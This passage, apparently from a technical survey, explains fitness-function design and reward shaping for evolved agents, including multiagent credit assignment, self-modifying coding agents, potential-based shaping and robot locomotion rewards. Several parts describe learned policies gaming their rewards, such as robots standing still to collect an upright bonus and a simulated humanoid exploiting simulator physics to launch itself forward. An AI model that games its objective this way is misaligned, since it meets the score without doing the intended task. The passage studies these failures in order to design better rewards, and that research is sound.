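In *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Colby and Tumer (2012) report that using difference evaluations as fitness improved the performance of coevolved teams by up to 50 per cent. When they also biased the search by using a "hall of fame" to approximate ideal partners, the improvement was up to 75 per cent. Typical gains may be smaller. They later pointed out that nobody had worked out in theory when difference evaluations make agents more likely to choose the best actions, and derived conditions for this.

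The difficulty is finding out what the team would have scored without the agent. A simulator can remove C from the recording of an episode and recalculate the score, but this assumes that A and B would have done exactly the same things without C. Running the episode again without C avoids that assumption but takes an extra trial per agent. Both methods may be impossible with real robots. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues estimate the team's score from local information when its formula is unknown or no agent can observe the whole system.

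*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same subtraction to policy-gradient training of language models that work together. The simplest alternative is to give every agent the same final reward. Under the paper's method, a helper gets a credit of 1 if its contribution turns a wrong final answer into a right one, and 0 if the answer would have been right anyway. The agent that gives the final answer needs a different reward, because removing it would leave no answer to score. Its reward combines the team's result with its own result when working alone.

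### When several agents must act together

Difference evaluations fail when no single agent can change the team's score, as can happen when a heavy ball worth 10 points takes three robots to lift.

| Robots at the ball | Team's score | Difference evaluation of each robot there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

The first two robots to reach the ball get no credit. If a random robot is at the ball at the right moment 5 per cent of the time, three independent ones will all be there only once in 8,000 attempts. This is the bootstrap problem again, and subtracting one flat score from another doesn't help, because the result is also flat. The last row shows the opposite failure. With four robots at the ball, the team can spare any one of them, so all four get the same fitness as an idle robot, even though the team has succeeded.

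*D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) addresses the first failure by adding imaginary partners, so that fitness rises as the team gets closer to success. It calculates how much the team would gain from extra copies of an agent, then divides that gain by the number of copies. A single robot at the heavy ball would need two copies to lift it, so it earns 10/2 = 5. Once a second robot arrives, one copy is enough and each robot earns 10.

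The imaginary partners can also make the scores misleading. Three robots waiting at three different balls earn 5 each, even though the team scores nothing. In this example, a robot can still do better by joining another, which raises its own fitness to 10. But copies help only if the missing partners should do what the agent is already doing. If one robot has to hold a gate open while another carries the ball through, a second robot at the gate doesn't help.

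In another response from the same research group, *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer change the task over time by varying the number of agents it requires and the size of the environment. For the heavy ball, training could start with a ball that one robot can lift, then move to one that takes two. They found that such a sequence can overcome the sparse reward that strong dependence between agents creates. The method requires a task that comes in easier versions, and skills that carry over from one version to the next.

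In *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution*, Rockefeller, Khadka and Tumer (2020) instead train a network to predict fitness from the situations and actions in an episode. The network turns a single episode score into an evaluation of each action, much like the critic in ERL. In a simulation where several rovers had to do a task at the same time, the only coevolved teams that learned anything when the task required close cooperation were those with these critics. A critic still needs some variation in the scores it learns from, so this result doesn't mean that critics remove the need for a first success.

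*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists problems that these methods leave open, including estimating "what if" scores for large teams, handling changes in team membership, and working with agents whose goals only partly agree.

### Crediting an ancestor for its descendants

Some changes help only in later generations, which matters for coding agents that modify themselves. Such an agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent makes a child by editing a copy of this program, while the model's weights stay the same. A better editing tool might not help the agent solve more test problems, but it could make all its descendants better at improving themselves. An agent could also score well because of a trick that suits the test problems but doesn't help its descendants improve.

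These systems are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. It keeps an archive of all its agents and picks parents roughly in proportion to their benchmark scores, with a preference for agents that have few children. The number of descendants an agent is likely to have therefore depends on its own score.

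Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether that score predicts how good an agent's descendants will be. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a similar system called SICA and their own Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). For each agent, they compared the measure the system used to choose parents with the best average score among the agent's descendants. They used a 60-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages.

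| System | Measure used | Correlation, SWE-bench subset | Correlation, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| DGM | agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| HGM | score of the whole lineage | 0.778 | 0.626 |

These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. A correlation of 0.444 means that an agent's own score accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score, and the other three correlations for own scores are lower. Without the weighting, HGM's measure still did best, but its lead was much smaller on the SWE-bench subset, where its correlation was 0.512, compared with 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for DGM.

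A lineage score could have an unfair advantage, since it might include the same descendant it is supposed to predict. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant. But measurement noise may still explain part of the mismatch between an agent's own score and its descendants' performance. An agent tested on a few problems has an unreliable score, which would predict poorly even if ability were passed on perfectly. A lineage score uses more test results, which alone makes it steadier. The correlations also come from three different search trees. They support the practical claim that a lineage score is a better guide, but they don't show how often a weak agent truly has strong descendants.

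### How the lineage score works

HGM scores an agent by pooling the test results of the agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

lineage score = passed tests in the clade / all tests in the clade

Suppose agent X passes 6 out of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 and 5. Agent Y passes only 4, but both its children pass 7. X's lineage score is 15/30 (50 per cent) and Y's is 18/30 (60 per cent). A system that ranks agents by their own scores would favour X as a parent, whereas HGM would favour Y.

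HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose an agent, because a lineage score based on few tests may be wrong. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the agent's lineage score and picks the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest score. The distribution is wide when there are few results and narrows as they accumulate. HGM also narrows all the distributions as its budget runs out. If X and Y were the only candidates, it would choose Y about 78 per cent of the time at the start and about 94 per cent once three quarters of the budget had been used.

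A new agent has no descendants, so at first its lineage score depends on its own tests. Learning more takes time and money because the system has to create and test children. HGM saves some of both by deciding separately when to create an agent and when to test one, so it doesn't have to run a fixed number of further tests on an agent that fails its first ones. It adds a new agent only when the number of agents is no more than the number of tests raised to the power 0.6. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows roughly 55 agents, averaging about 15 tests each.

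Wang and colleagues compared the three systems with a limit of 800 tests and the same starting agent, which solved 40 per cent of the 60-problem SWE-bench subset. HGM's final agent solved 56.7 per cent, DGM's 53.3 and SICA's 50.0, although SICA ran into repeated errors before using its full budget. HGM's lead over DGM is only two problems. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since HGM used 517 processor hours and DGM used 1,231. Some of that saving comes from running tests and modifications in parallel, which doesn't require a lineage score.

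In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the success rate from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Because the search had used those same problems, Wang and colleagues also tried the final agent on new problems from a related benchmark. It solved 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent, so the improvement carried over. The larger run did not compare HGM with DGM or SICA.

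They also prove that a system which knew each agent's true potential could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, and that each modification uses one unit of the budget while finding proofs uses none. An agent's true potential is the expected performance of the best agent that its lineage will eventually produce. HGM's score is instead the average performance of the lineage so far, so a lineage with one excellent agent and many failures can score lower than one whose agents are all mediocre. HGM reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often, which gives their results more weight in the average.

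Newer systems look for better evidence about what descendants inherit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lineages handled the same task to isolate the changes that descendants inherit and benefit from. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a judge compare agents in pairs and chooses parents by a ranking based on wins across the whole tree.

Published scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that solved 78.3 per cent of the 60-problem subset, compared with HGM's 56.7 per cent. But the two systems used different language models, and a better model can raise the scores of every agent in a tree, so the gap doesn't measure how well each system chooses its parents.

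## When does reward shaping help an evolving agent, and when does it harm?

When every policy scores zero, a researcher can use reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that is useful on the way to the goal, such as approaching the ball before fetching it. Shaping helps an evolving agent if it gives better failed attempts higher scores than worse ones, and does harm if the agent can collect the extra rewards without doing the task. Reinforcement learning has a well-known way to add such rewards without changing which policy is best, but that method barely helps an algorithm that scores whole episodes.

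### Paying for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. An agent that keeps stepping forward and back gains 1 point per round trip, and with enough time it earns more than it would by going to the goal.

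The remedy is to make each step back lose the same bonus that a step forward gains. A step forward still yields 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose paper the slides explain, gave the general rule. The researcher assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every situation s, with higher numbers for more promising situations. The extra reward for moving from s to the next situation s′ is

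F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. They proved that this extra reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It shifts the expected future reward from situation s by −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. The agent is already in s when it chooses an action, so the shift is the same for all its options and doesn't affect which is best. Klassen adds that the shift is the same for every policy, not just the optimal one, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

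Potential-based shaping can still speed up reinforcement learning, because many of its methods learn from individual steps. An action that brings the robot closer to the ball earns a reward immediately, before the ball reaches the mat. For a method that estimates the value of each action, the potential has the same effect as starting with different estimates. But the benefit is sometimes small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping rewards, although the results depended much less on how large the rewards were.

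### What is left after a whole episode

An evolutionary algorithm uses only the total. Over an episode of N steps without a discount, the shaping rewards come to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same result with a discount, which multiplies the final potential by γ^N. The final potential can change which policy is best because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends, whereas no action affects the starting potential. In Grześ's example, one ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Without a discount, the first is worth 110 after shaping and the second 1,000,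 so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at every ending, though any other constant would also work if it were the same for all endings.

With this correction, shaping changes every policy's fitness by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), if all episodes start in the same state. So a genetic algorithm picks the same parents, and an ES that ranks its scores or subtracts their average makes the same update.

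For example, suppose the potential is the number of metres by which the fetching robot has got closer to the ball. A robot that gets 8 metres closer collects 8 points on the way and loses them all on the last step. It ends up with the same total as a robot that never moved. The form of shaping that is guaranteed to be safe therefore can't solve the bootstrap problem for an algorithm that uses only total scores. (A hybrid such as ERL could still benefit, because its critic learns from individual steps.)

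Grześ found a similar limit for R-max, a reinforcement learning method that builds a model of its environment and plans as if unexplored situations were highly rewarding. If shaping doesn't change the policy that R-max computes, R-max explores exactly as it did before, even if the potential is very informative.

Potential-based shaping can affect evolution if episodes start in different situations, because the amount it subtracts from a policy's score, Φ(s₀), then varies with the start. If Φ(s₀) is a good estimate of what a typical policy scores from that start, subtracting it removes some of the luck of an easy or difficult start. PPO's advantages did much the same in the volleyball game. A poor estimate adds noise instead. In a simulator, it is simpler to give all policies the same starts.

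### When the discount doesn't match

Researchers often reuse reward functions written for reinforcement learning. This can cause a problem if the shaping reward contains a discount but the evolutionary algorithm adds up rewards without one, because the potentials no longer cancel.

Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the ball in metres, γ is 0.99, and the robot starts 10 metres away. If it stays where it is, each step pays

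0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.1

A robot that stands still away from the ball collects 60 points over 600 steps, while one that drives to the ball in 100 steps and stays there gets only about 15. These shaping rewards would be harmless to a reinforcement learning method that discounts future rewards at the same rate, but with whole-episode scoring they reward the robot for staying away from the ball. The researcher can prevent this by setting γ to 1 in the shaping reward or by discounting the rewards when calculating fitness.

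### Keeping the final potential

Shaping helps selection among policies that all fail only if it changes how they rank. The easiest way to do this is to leave the final state's potential in the score. The robot that got 8 metres closer to the ball then scores 8, and the one that never moved scores 0. The shaping becomes a bonus for where the agent ends up, regardless of how it got there.

If the potential counts the milestones that the robot has reached in order, keeping the final potential in the score turns the Needle function into LeadingOnes, which the (1+1) algorithm solves far sooner. Setting the final potential to zero leaves the score as Needle.

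The same idea could help with the Sudoku puzzles that Zheng and colleagues used, where the language model got a reward only for a complete solution. A point for each correctly filled cell would distinguish between perturbed models even if none of them solved a puzzle. But it could also favour a model that fills in the easy cells quickly and gets stuck on the rest.

Researchers may keep the final potential by accident. Grześ notes that if episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, they can end in any situation. If researchers add potential-based rewards but forget to correct for the final potential, they therefore give the agent a bonus for its final position. This bonus is deceptive when a wall stands between the robot and the ball.

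The same mistake can harm a team. Grześ gives an example with two agents that each act twice. The first agent's first move determines whether they take a safe 9 points or play for more. If they play for more, they get 10 points for choosing the same action in the second round and lose 10 for choosing different ones. If the situation after a mismatch has a potential of more than 20, every other situation has a potential of zero, and there is no discount, the team's best plan is to choose different actions deliberately.

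Keeping the bonus small reduces the risk. If success adds 100 points to the score and the final potential is between 0 and 10, a policy that always succeeds scores at least 90 points more than one that always fails. The bonus can still reverse smaller differences in success rate. A policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and always gets the full bonus scores 105 on average, while one that always succeeds but gets no bonus scores 100.

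A shaping reward can change how policies rank without changing which one is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, of which potential-based shaping is only one kind. The ideal shaping reward for evolution would reorder the failing policies and still rank the best policy first. Finding one requires some knowledge of the task, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies for any potential if the researcher handles the end of the episode correctly.

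### A bonus for staying upright

Many shaping rewards are not potential-based. In simulated walking tasks, for example, the robot often gets a fixed bonus for every step it stays upright. In most of these tasks, a fall ends the episode, so the bonus rewards survival.

Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, list the components of the reward in PyBullet, a widely used physics simulator. For all its walking robots except the humanoid, they are as follows:

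| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Progress | speed towards the target |
| Staying upright | +1 per step |
| Electricity cost | −2 × average of (motor command × joint speed) |
| Stall cost | −0.1 × average squared motor command |
| Joints at their limit | −0.1 for each joint |
| Falling | −1 |

An episode lasts for up to 1,000 steps. A robot that stands still throughout earns 1,000 points for staying upright. Its joints don't move, so it gets no electricity penalty. If it holds its posture with motor commands of 0.5, the stall penalty is 0.025 per step, and its total is 975.

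Suppose another robot lurches forward and falls after 300 steps. If its progress is worth 0.5 points per step after costs, it earns 1.5 points per step including the bonus, or about 450 points. It would have to stay up for 650 steps to match the robot that stands still. Without the bonus, the lurching robot earns about 150 points and the standing robot loses 25, so selection favours the robot that has begun to move.

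A robot that walked at the same speed for all 1,000 steps would earn 1,500 points with the bonus, so walking is still the best strategy. But standing still is a local optimum, like the parked strategy in Breakout.

A potential-based version of the bonus would be much weaker. If the potential is 1 when the robot is upright and 0 when it has fallen, standing still adds nothing to the score if rewards are not discounted, and a fall subtracts one point in total rather than one point for every remaining step.

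### Four algorithms with and without the bonus

Milano and Nolfi tested the effect of the bonus directly on three simulated robots. PyBullet's Hopper has one leg and its Walker2D has two, and neither can tip over sideways. The third robot, Bipedal Hardcore, has two legs and must cross difficult ground with obstacles.

They trained each robot with four algorithms: the ES of Salimans and colleagues, PPO, TD3 and SAC. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) modifies DDPG by training two critics and using the lower of their predictions, which makes it less likely to overestimate an action's value. SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a reward for keeping the policy's actions random, which encourages exploration.

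They ran each combination ten times with the upright bonus and ten times without it. They then tested the best agent from each run for five episodes and measured how far it travelled. Measuring distance was essential because scores from the two reward functions can't be compared, and a robot that goes nowhere can still score well with the bonus.

On Hopper and Walker2D, the effect depended on the algorithm:

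| Algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| ES | learned to walk | stood still |
| PPO | fell after a few steps | travelled further |
| TD3 | failed on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | improved |
| SAC | walked in most runs | similar average, less variation between runs |

On Bipedal Hardcore, all four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far with it. This was true even of PPO, which depended on the bonus for the other two robots.

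Milano and Nolfi conclude that the bonus helps agents that can't otherwise learn to walk and harms those that can. SAC's results also fit this rule. The average hardly changed but the variation shrank, which suggests that the bonus rescued runs that would have failed and held back the others. A researcher can't tell from the rule in advance which case applies, but can find out by doing a few runs without the bonus.

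PPO might have depended less on the bonus if Milano and Nolfi had used different settings. They took the settings, where possible, from a public collection for standard tasks, and other researchers may have tuned those settings for the standard reward, which includes the bonus. The ES agents might also have started walking with more training. The runs on Hopper and Walker2D seem to have lasted two million steps, although their preprint gives the figure as 2⁶. But Pagliuca and colleagues trained an ES for 50 million steps with the full PyBullet reward, and most of the robots ended up standing still.

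### Why the same bonus has opposite effects

Pagliuca et al. and Milano and Nolfi both point to the noise in PPO's actions, which also kept its agents from parking in Breakout. The noise jerks the robot's joints, so the robot has to learn to stay upright before it can learn to walk, and the bonus rewards that progress. Without that noise, some ES policies can lurch forward from the start without first learning to balance. Others can stand still, and with the bonus they score higher than the ones that lurch forward.

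This can't be the whole explanation, because the bonus helped TD3, whose policy is also deterministic. Milano and Nolfi suggest that the algorithms also differ in how well they explore.

Discounting may be another reason. An ES adds up the rewards from all 1,000 steps, so it scores the robot that stands still at 975 and the one that falls after 300 steps at about 450. A reinforcement learning method with a typical discount of 0.99 per step reverses that ranking. Measured from the start, it values standing still at just under 100 points and the robot that falls at about 143, because that robot earns more per step and its fall is too far away to matter much. This would also explain why TD3 could benefit from the bonus without getting stuck, but neither study tested the effect of discounting.

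### Designing a reward for an evolution strategy

Pagliuca and colleagues first ran an ES and PPO with the standard PyBullet rewards, repeating each experiment ten times. The ES scored higher than PPO on four of the five robots, yet the PPO robots were much better at walking to the target. On those four robots, most ES runs produced a posture in which the robot could stay still. PPO scored higher on the fifth robot, the humanoid, which moved on the spot to delay its fall when trained with the ES.

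They then designed a reward function for the ES, starting with progress alone. Whenever evolution found an unwanted behaviour, they added a term to discourage it:

- Hopper and Walker2D learned to walk with progress as their only reward.
- HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, failed to use all its joints properly in some runs. A penalty of 0.1 for each joint at its limit solved this.
- Ant, a four-legged robot, still slid forward and fell in some runs, or didn't move at all. An upright bonus of 0.01 per step and a stall cost with a weight of 0.01 led to good walking in every run.
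- The humanoid exploited the simulator. It pushed its joints past their limits for several steps, then reversed its motors, so that their force combined with the force the simulator used to push the joints back. This launched it towards the target, after which it fell. Pagliuca and colleagues penalised it for pushing its joints past their limits, set the upright bonus to 0.75 per step and added a small penalty for facing away from the target. It then did rather well in most runs.

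Whether an upright bonus harms an ES therefore depends on its size. Over a full episode, Ant's new bonus was worth at most 10 points, compared with 1,000 under the standard reward. With 10 points for standing still, a robot would need an average progress reward of only 0.01 per step to earn as much by walking. The humanoid needed a larger bonus, perhaps because it falls more easily, but 0.75 per step was still much less than the standard 2.

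Robots trained with PPO walked much worse with the new rewards than with the original ones, except for the humanoid. Hopper and Walker2D never improved, while HalfCheetah and Ant improved at first and then got worse. Pagliuca and colleagues say PPO needs a large upright bonus to start learning and to keep its progress.

### What a comparison on one reward function shows

In the experiments by Pagliuca and colleagues, whether the ES or PPO looked better depended on both the rewards and the measure reported. The ES looked better for most of the robots when they were compared by score with the standard rewards. When they were compared by distance, PPO looked far better with the standard rewards, but the ES looked better on most robots with the new rewards. Milano and Nolfi even say that comparing algorithms without optimising the reward function for each one "can be useless".

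This is a fair criticism of comparisons meant to show which algorithm learns a task best. Someone who has to use a fixed reward function, for example because it measures actual costs, can still find out which algorithm scores highest on it. But the upright bonus exists only to make walking easier to learn, so a comparison that includes it partly measures how well the bonus suits each algorithm.

Tuning the reward separately for each algorithm also raises a fairness problem. Pagliuca and colleagues adjusted the reward several times after watching the ES agents' behaviour, then used the final version for PPO without similar adjustments. This shows that a good reward for one method can be a bad one for the other, but not which method would win if both had received equal tuning. A fairer comparison would give each algorithm the same budget for trying out rewards, perhaps using automatic reward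 design, and judge them all by distance travelled.

The rules for ending an episode need the same care, since they determine how much bonus a robot loses by falling. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) examined reward and termination rules, among other design choices in simulated walking tasks, and found that such choices can contribute to the brittleness of many reinforcement learning results. For an ES, a useful test is to remove the upright bonus but keep the rule that a fall ends the episode. If the robots then learn to walk, they didn't need the bonus. If they still fail, the Ant results suggest trying a bonus of about a hundredth of the usual size before a larger one.

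## How can a fitness function be rebuilt so that degenerate strategies do not pay?

When a fitness function adds up separate rewards, an agent can collect one and ignore the rest, like the robots that stood still to collect the bonus for staying upright. A researcher can instead combine the rewards so that none earns a score on its own, or remove a reward once the agents no longer need it.

### Three factors for a small robot

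A classic example comes from Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*. They wanted Khepera, a round robot 5.5 centimetres wide with two wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors, to drive around a narrow looped corridor without hitting the walls. Its score was

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the strongest proximity sensor reading. All three run from 0 to 1. Forward and backward motion count equally towards V, but Δv depends on direction and is largest when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions.

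Each factor removes a different degenerate strategy:

- Without V, a robot could get full marks by standing still in an open spot.
- Without 1 − √Δv, it could spin on the spot at full speed.
- Without 1 − i, it could scrape along a wall, or push against one while its wheels slipped, because V measures how fast the wheels turn and not how far the robot travels.

The square root increases the penalty for small differences in wheel speed. A difference of 0.04 lowers the score by 20 per cent, compared with 4 per cent without the root. But a robot can still score by spinning at less than full speed. If its wheels turn at a fraction x of full speed, Δv is also x, so in open space it scores x(1 − √x). This peaks at about 0.15, when x is 4/9. A robot that drives straight at the same wheel speed scores 0.44, so selection still favours driving straight.

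Floreano and Mondada ran the whole process on the real robot, using a genetic algorithm with a population of 80 networks. Each network drove for 24 seconds. The robot then moved at random for five seconds so that the next network did not start where the previous one had stopped. A generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took about 65 hours.

In the first generations, the best networks drove straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second, and most of the others rotated in place. Since the robot's top speed was 80 millimetres per second, driving straight that slowly in open space would have scored about 0.025, and spinning at the same wheel speed about 0.021. Both scores are tiny, but they differ, and they rise with speed. By about the 50th generation, the best networks drove full laps smoothly without touching the walls.

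The evolved networks never drove the robot faster than 48 millimetres per second, even when evolution continued to generation 200. Floreano and Mondada explain that the sensors and motors updated only every 0.3 seconds. At top speed the robot would have moved 24 millimetres between updates, in a corridor that left it only 12 to 32 millimetres of room on each side. The networks also always evolved to drive with the side carrying six of the eight sensors facing forward, although the formula treats both directions alike. The fitness function ruled out three useless strategies but left the robot's speed and direction to evolve.

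### Why multiply instead of adding?

Suppose we average the three terms with equal weights instead of multiplying them. The last two rows of this table use made-up values for an early policy that moves clumsily and a later one that drives well.

| Behaviour | V | 1 − √Δv | 1 − i | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in open space | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Spinning at full speed in open space | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
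| Pushing against a wall, wheels slipping | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Driving clumsily | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Driving well | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

When fitness is the average, standing still scores two thirds of the maximum. The good driver scores only slightly higher, and the clumsy driver, which evolution needs as an intermediate step, scores lower. Inaction is therefore a local optimum, as in the mountain car problem. With the product, standing still scores zero and the clumsy driver outscores all three degenerate strategies.

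Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The clumsy driver beats the robot that stands still only if speed counts for more than 57 per cent of the average. With speed at 60 per cent and the other terms at 20 per cent each, standing still falls to 0.40 and clumsy driving scores 0.42. But spinning and pushing against a wall now score 0.80, well above the good driver's 0.66.

The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. Suppose a robot spends half its time parked in open space and the other half pushing at full speed against a wall. If we multiply the terms at every time step and then average, it scores zero. If we average each term over the episode first, V and 1 − i both come to 0.5, and their product is 0.25, even though the robot did nothing useful.

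A product is zero whenever one of its factors is zero, so a network that steers well but never moves gets no credit for steering. This did little harm on Khepera, because many random networks turn the wheels at least a little. But if we multiplied the fetching robot's scores for finding the ball, gripping it and reaching the mat, every policy that failed at any of the three would score zero, much as under the Needle function. Multiplication suits conditions that must hold at the same time, such as moving and keeping clear of walls. Achievements that come one after another are better scored by milestones, as in LeadingOnes.

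### How much should the designer specify?

The Khepera function scores how the robot drives, so a robot driving in wide circles in an empty hall would also score highly. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) call such functions behavioural and contrast them with aggregate functions, which score only what the robot has achieved. They sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer must know about the solution in advance. The examples below apply their classes to the fetching robot, and the last column counts the studies in their lists.

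| Class | What might earn points | Prior knowledge | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Copying a human driver's motor commands | very high | not listed |
| Behavioural | Turning towards the ball, closing the gripper around it | high | 10 |
| Functional incremental | Driving at first, later gripping, later fetching | moderate to high | 5 |
| Tailored | A ball on the mat, plus getting close to the ball | moderate | 24 |
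| Environmental incremental | A ball on the mat, in rooms that become harder | moderate | 2 |
| Competitive | Fetching more balls than a rival in the same room | very low to moderate | 2 |
| Aggregate | A ball on the mat | very low | 10 |

Putting more knowledge into a fitness function gives the search more help, but it also builds in the designer's assumptions. Even a small hint can be wrong. In the survey's example, a robot earns more points the closer it gets to a light. That reward can mislead it in a building full of walls, just as a bonus for nearing the ball can. An aggregate function contains no such hint, but it can run into the bootstrap problem, which is why, according to the survey, researchers long dismissed aggregate functions.

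The ten aggregate studies in the survey fit that explanation. Nine involve getting a robot to walk, drive or fly, and the tenth involves pushing an object. Results in such tasks can vary by degree, so even a score based purely on results can separate bad policies. For example, a robot that lurches forward ten centimetres has travelled further than one that lurches forward five. Success with these tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether an aggregate function would work for fetching a ball. We also can't use the survey to estimate how often each class fails, because Nelson and colleagues note that researchers probably did not publish most of their failures.

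They argue that for truly complex behaviour, behavioural and incremental functions mainly optimise strategies that humans have already designed. That is a strong objection if the aim is to discover something new, which is how they measure progress in the field. But human-designed strategies may be useful to someone who only needs a robot that avoids walls.

The amount of prior knowledge in a fitness function is also harder to judge than it looks from the table. In *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen point out that functions meant to be free of assumptions often result from a series of failed experiments. After each failure, the researcher guesses what went wrong and changes a term, so the final function may look simple but contains what the researcher learned along the way.

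Sometimes the designer can remove a term from the function and put the incentive into the environment. In a later experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada evolved a Khepera that periodically returned to a battery charger. According to the survey, the function contained only the speed and obstacle factors. Neither factor rewards visiting the charger, but the robot's simulated energy supply ran down, and recharging let it keep collecting points. Without the straightness factor, spinning could earn points again, but only until the energy ran out.

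### Pay for competence first, then only for winning

The survey suggests combining classes of fitness function by using a tailored function until some agents can do the task at least poorly, then scoring only success in competition with other agents. The two-mode function from the Capture the Flag study follows this principle, but switches separately for each controller.

In that study, Nelson and colleagues had each controller play two games per generation against another member of the population. A controller that won at least one game got its score only from the results: 3 points for two wins, 1 for a win and a draw, and 0.5 for a win and a loss. A controller without a win got

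−α(D − d) − s − m

Here d is the distance travelled by the team's best robot, D is half the length of the maze's longest side, and α is a constant. The first term becomes zero once d reaches D. The penalty s applies if a robot gets stuck, and m applies if the network commands more than the motors can do.

This arrangement closes two loopholes. First, a controller can't outscore a winner just by driving around, because it scores at most zero without a win and at least 0.5 with one. If we simply added a point per metre to the points for winning, a team that drove 20 metres around the maze and lost would outscore one that drove 5 metres and won both games. Second, a team gains nothing by guarding its own goal. If it parks in front of the goal and draws both games, it gets no points for the draws and receives the full penalty for not travelling.

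The designer's assumption that travelling is useful also loses influence over time. In each generation, the offspring of the better half of the population replaced the worse half. Once half of the controllers had won a game, those without a win were always replaced, however far they had driven.

This scoring is vulnerable to luck. After only two games, a controller that won one because its opponent got stuck ranks above every controller that won neither. Points also don't measure absolute skill, since a win over a weak opponent is worth as much as a win over a strong one. To measure skill separately, Nelson and colleagues took the best controller from each of four populations and played 240 games against a hand-written program. Two of the four won modest majorities, which is far from mastery but respectable for networks of around 5,000 connections that started with random weights.

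### Make the task easier first

Staging can also help when the first agents all score about the same. The researcher starts the population on an easier version of the task and makes it harder as the agents improve.

The best-known example is a prey-capture experiment that Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen published in 1997. As Duarte and colleagues describe it, the prey did not move at first, and Gomez and Miikkulainen increased its speed step by step. The easy versions helped evolution get started, and the resulting controllers were more efficient and more general than those evolved directly on the full task. A hunter still has to approach moving prey, so the skill from the first stage remains useful in the last.

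Staging doesn't always help. Duarte and colleagues also cite a study by Christensen and Dorigo, who evolved controllers for a group of connected robots that had to drive towards a light while avoiding holes. Neither training on the parts of the task in sequence nor making the environment gradually harder worked better than training on the whole task from the start.

The Capture the Flag study, *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, had a similar result. Two of its four populations played only in the hardest maze, while the other two worked their way through a series of mazes. The study also varied how opponents were chosen, so each combination of mazes and opponents had a single population. Two populations beat the hand-written program, one from each maze condition. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the easier mazes gave no clear advantage, probably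 because the first mode of the fitness function already dealt with the difficult start. With one run per combination, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect, but their explanation makes sense, since a second repair is likely to help less when the first already produces useful differences in score.

### A rescue in seven networks

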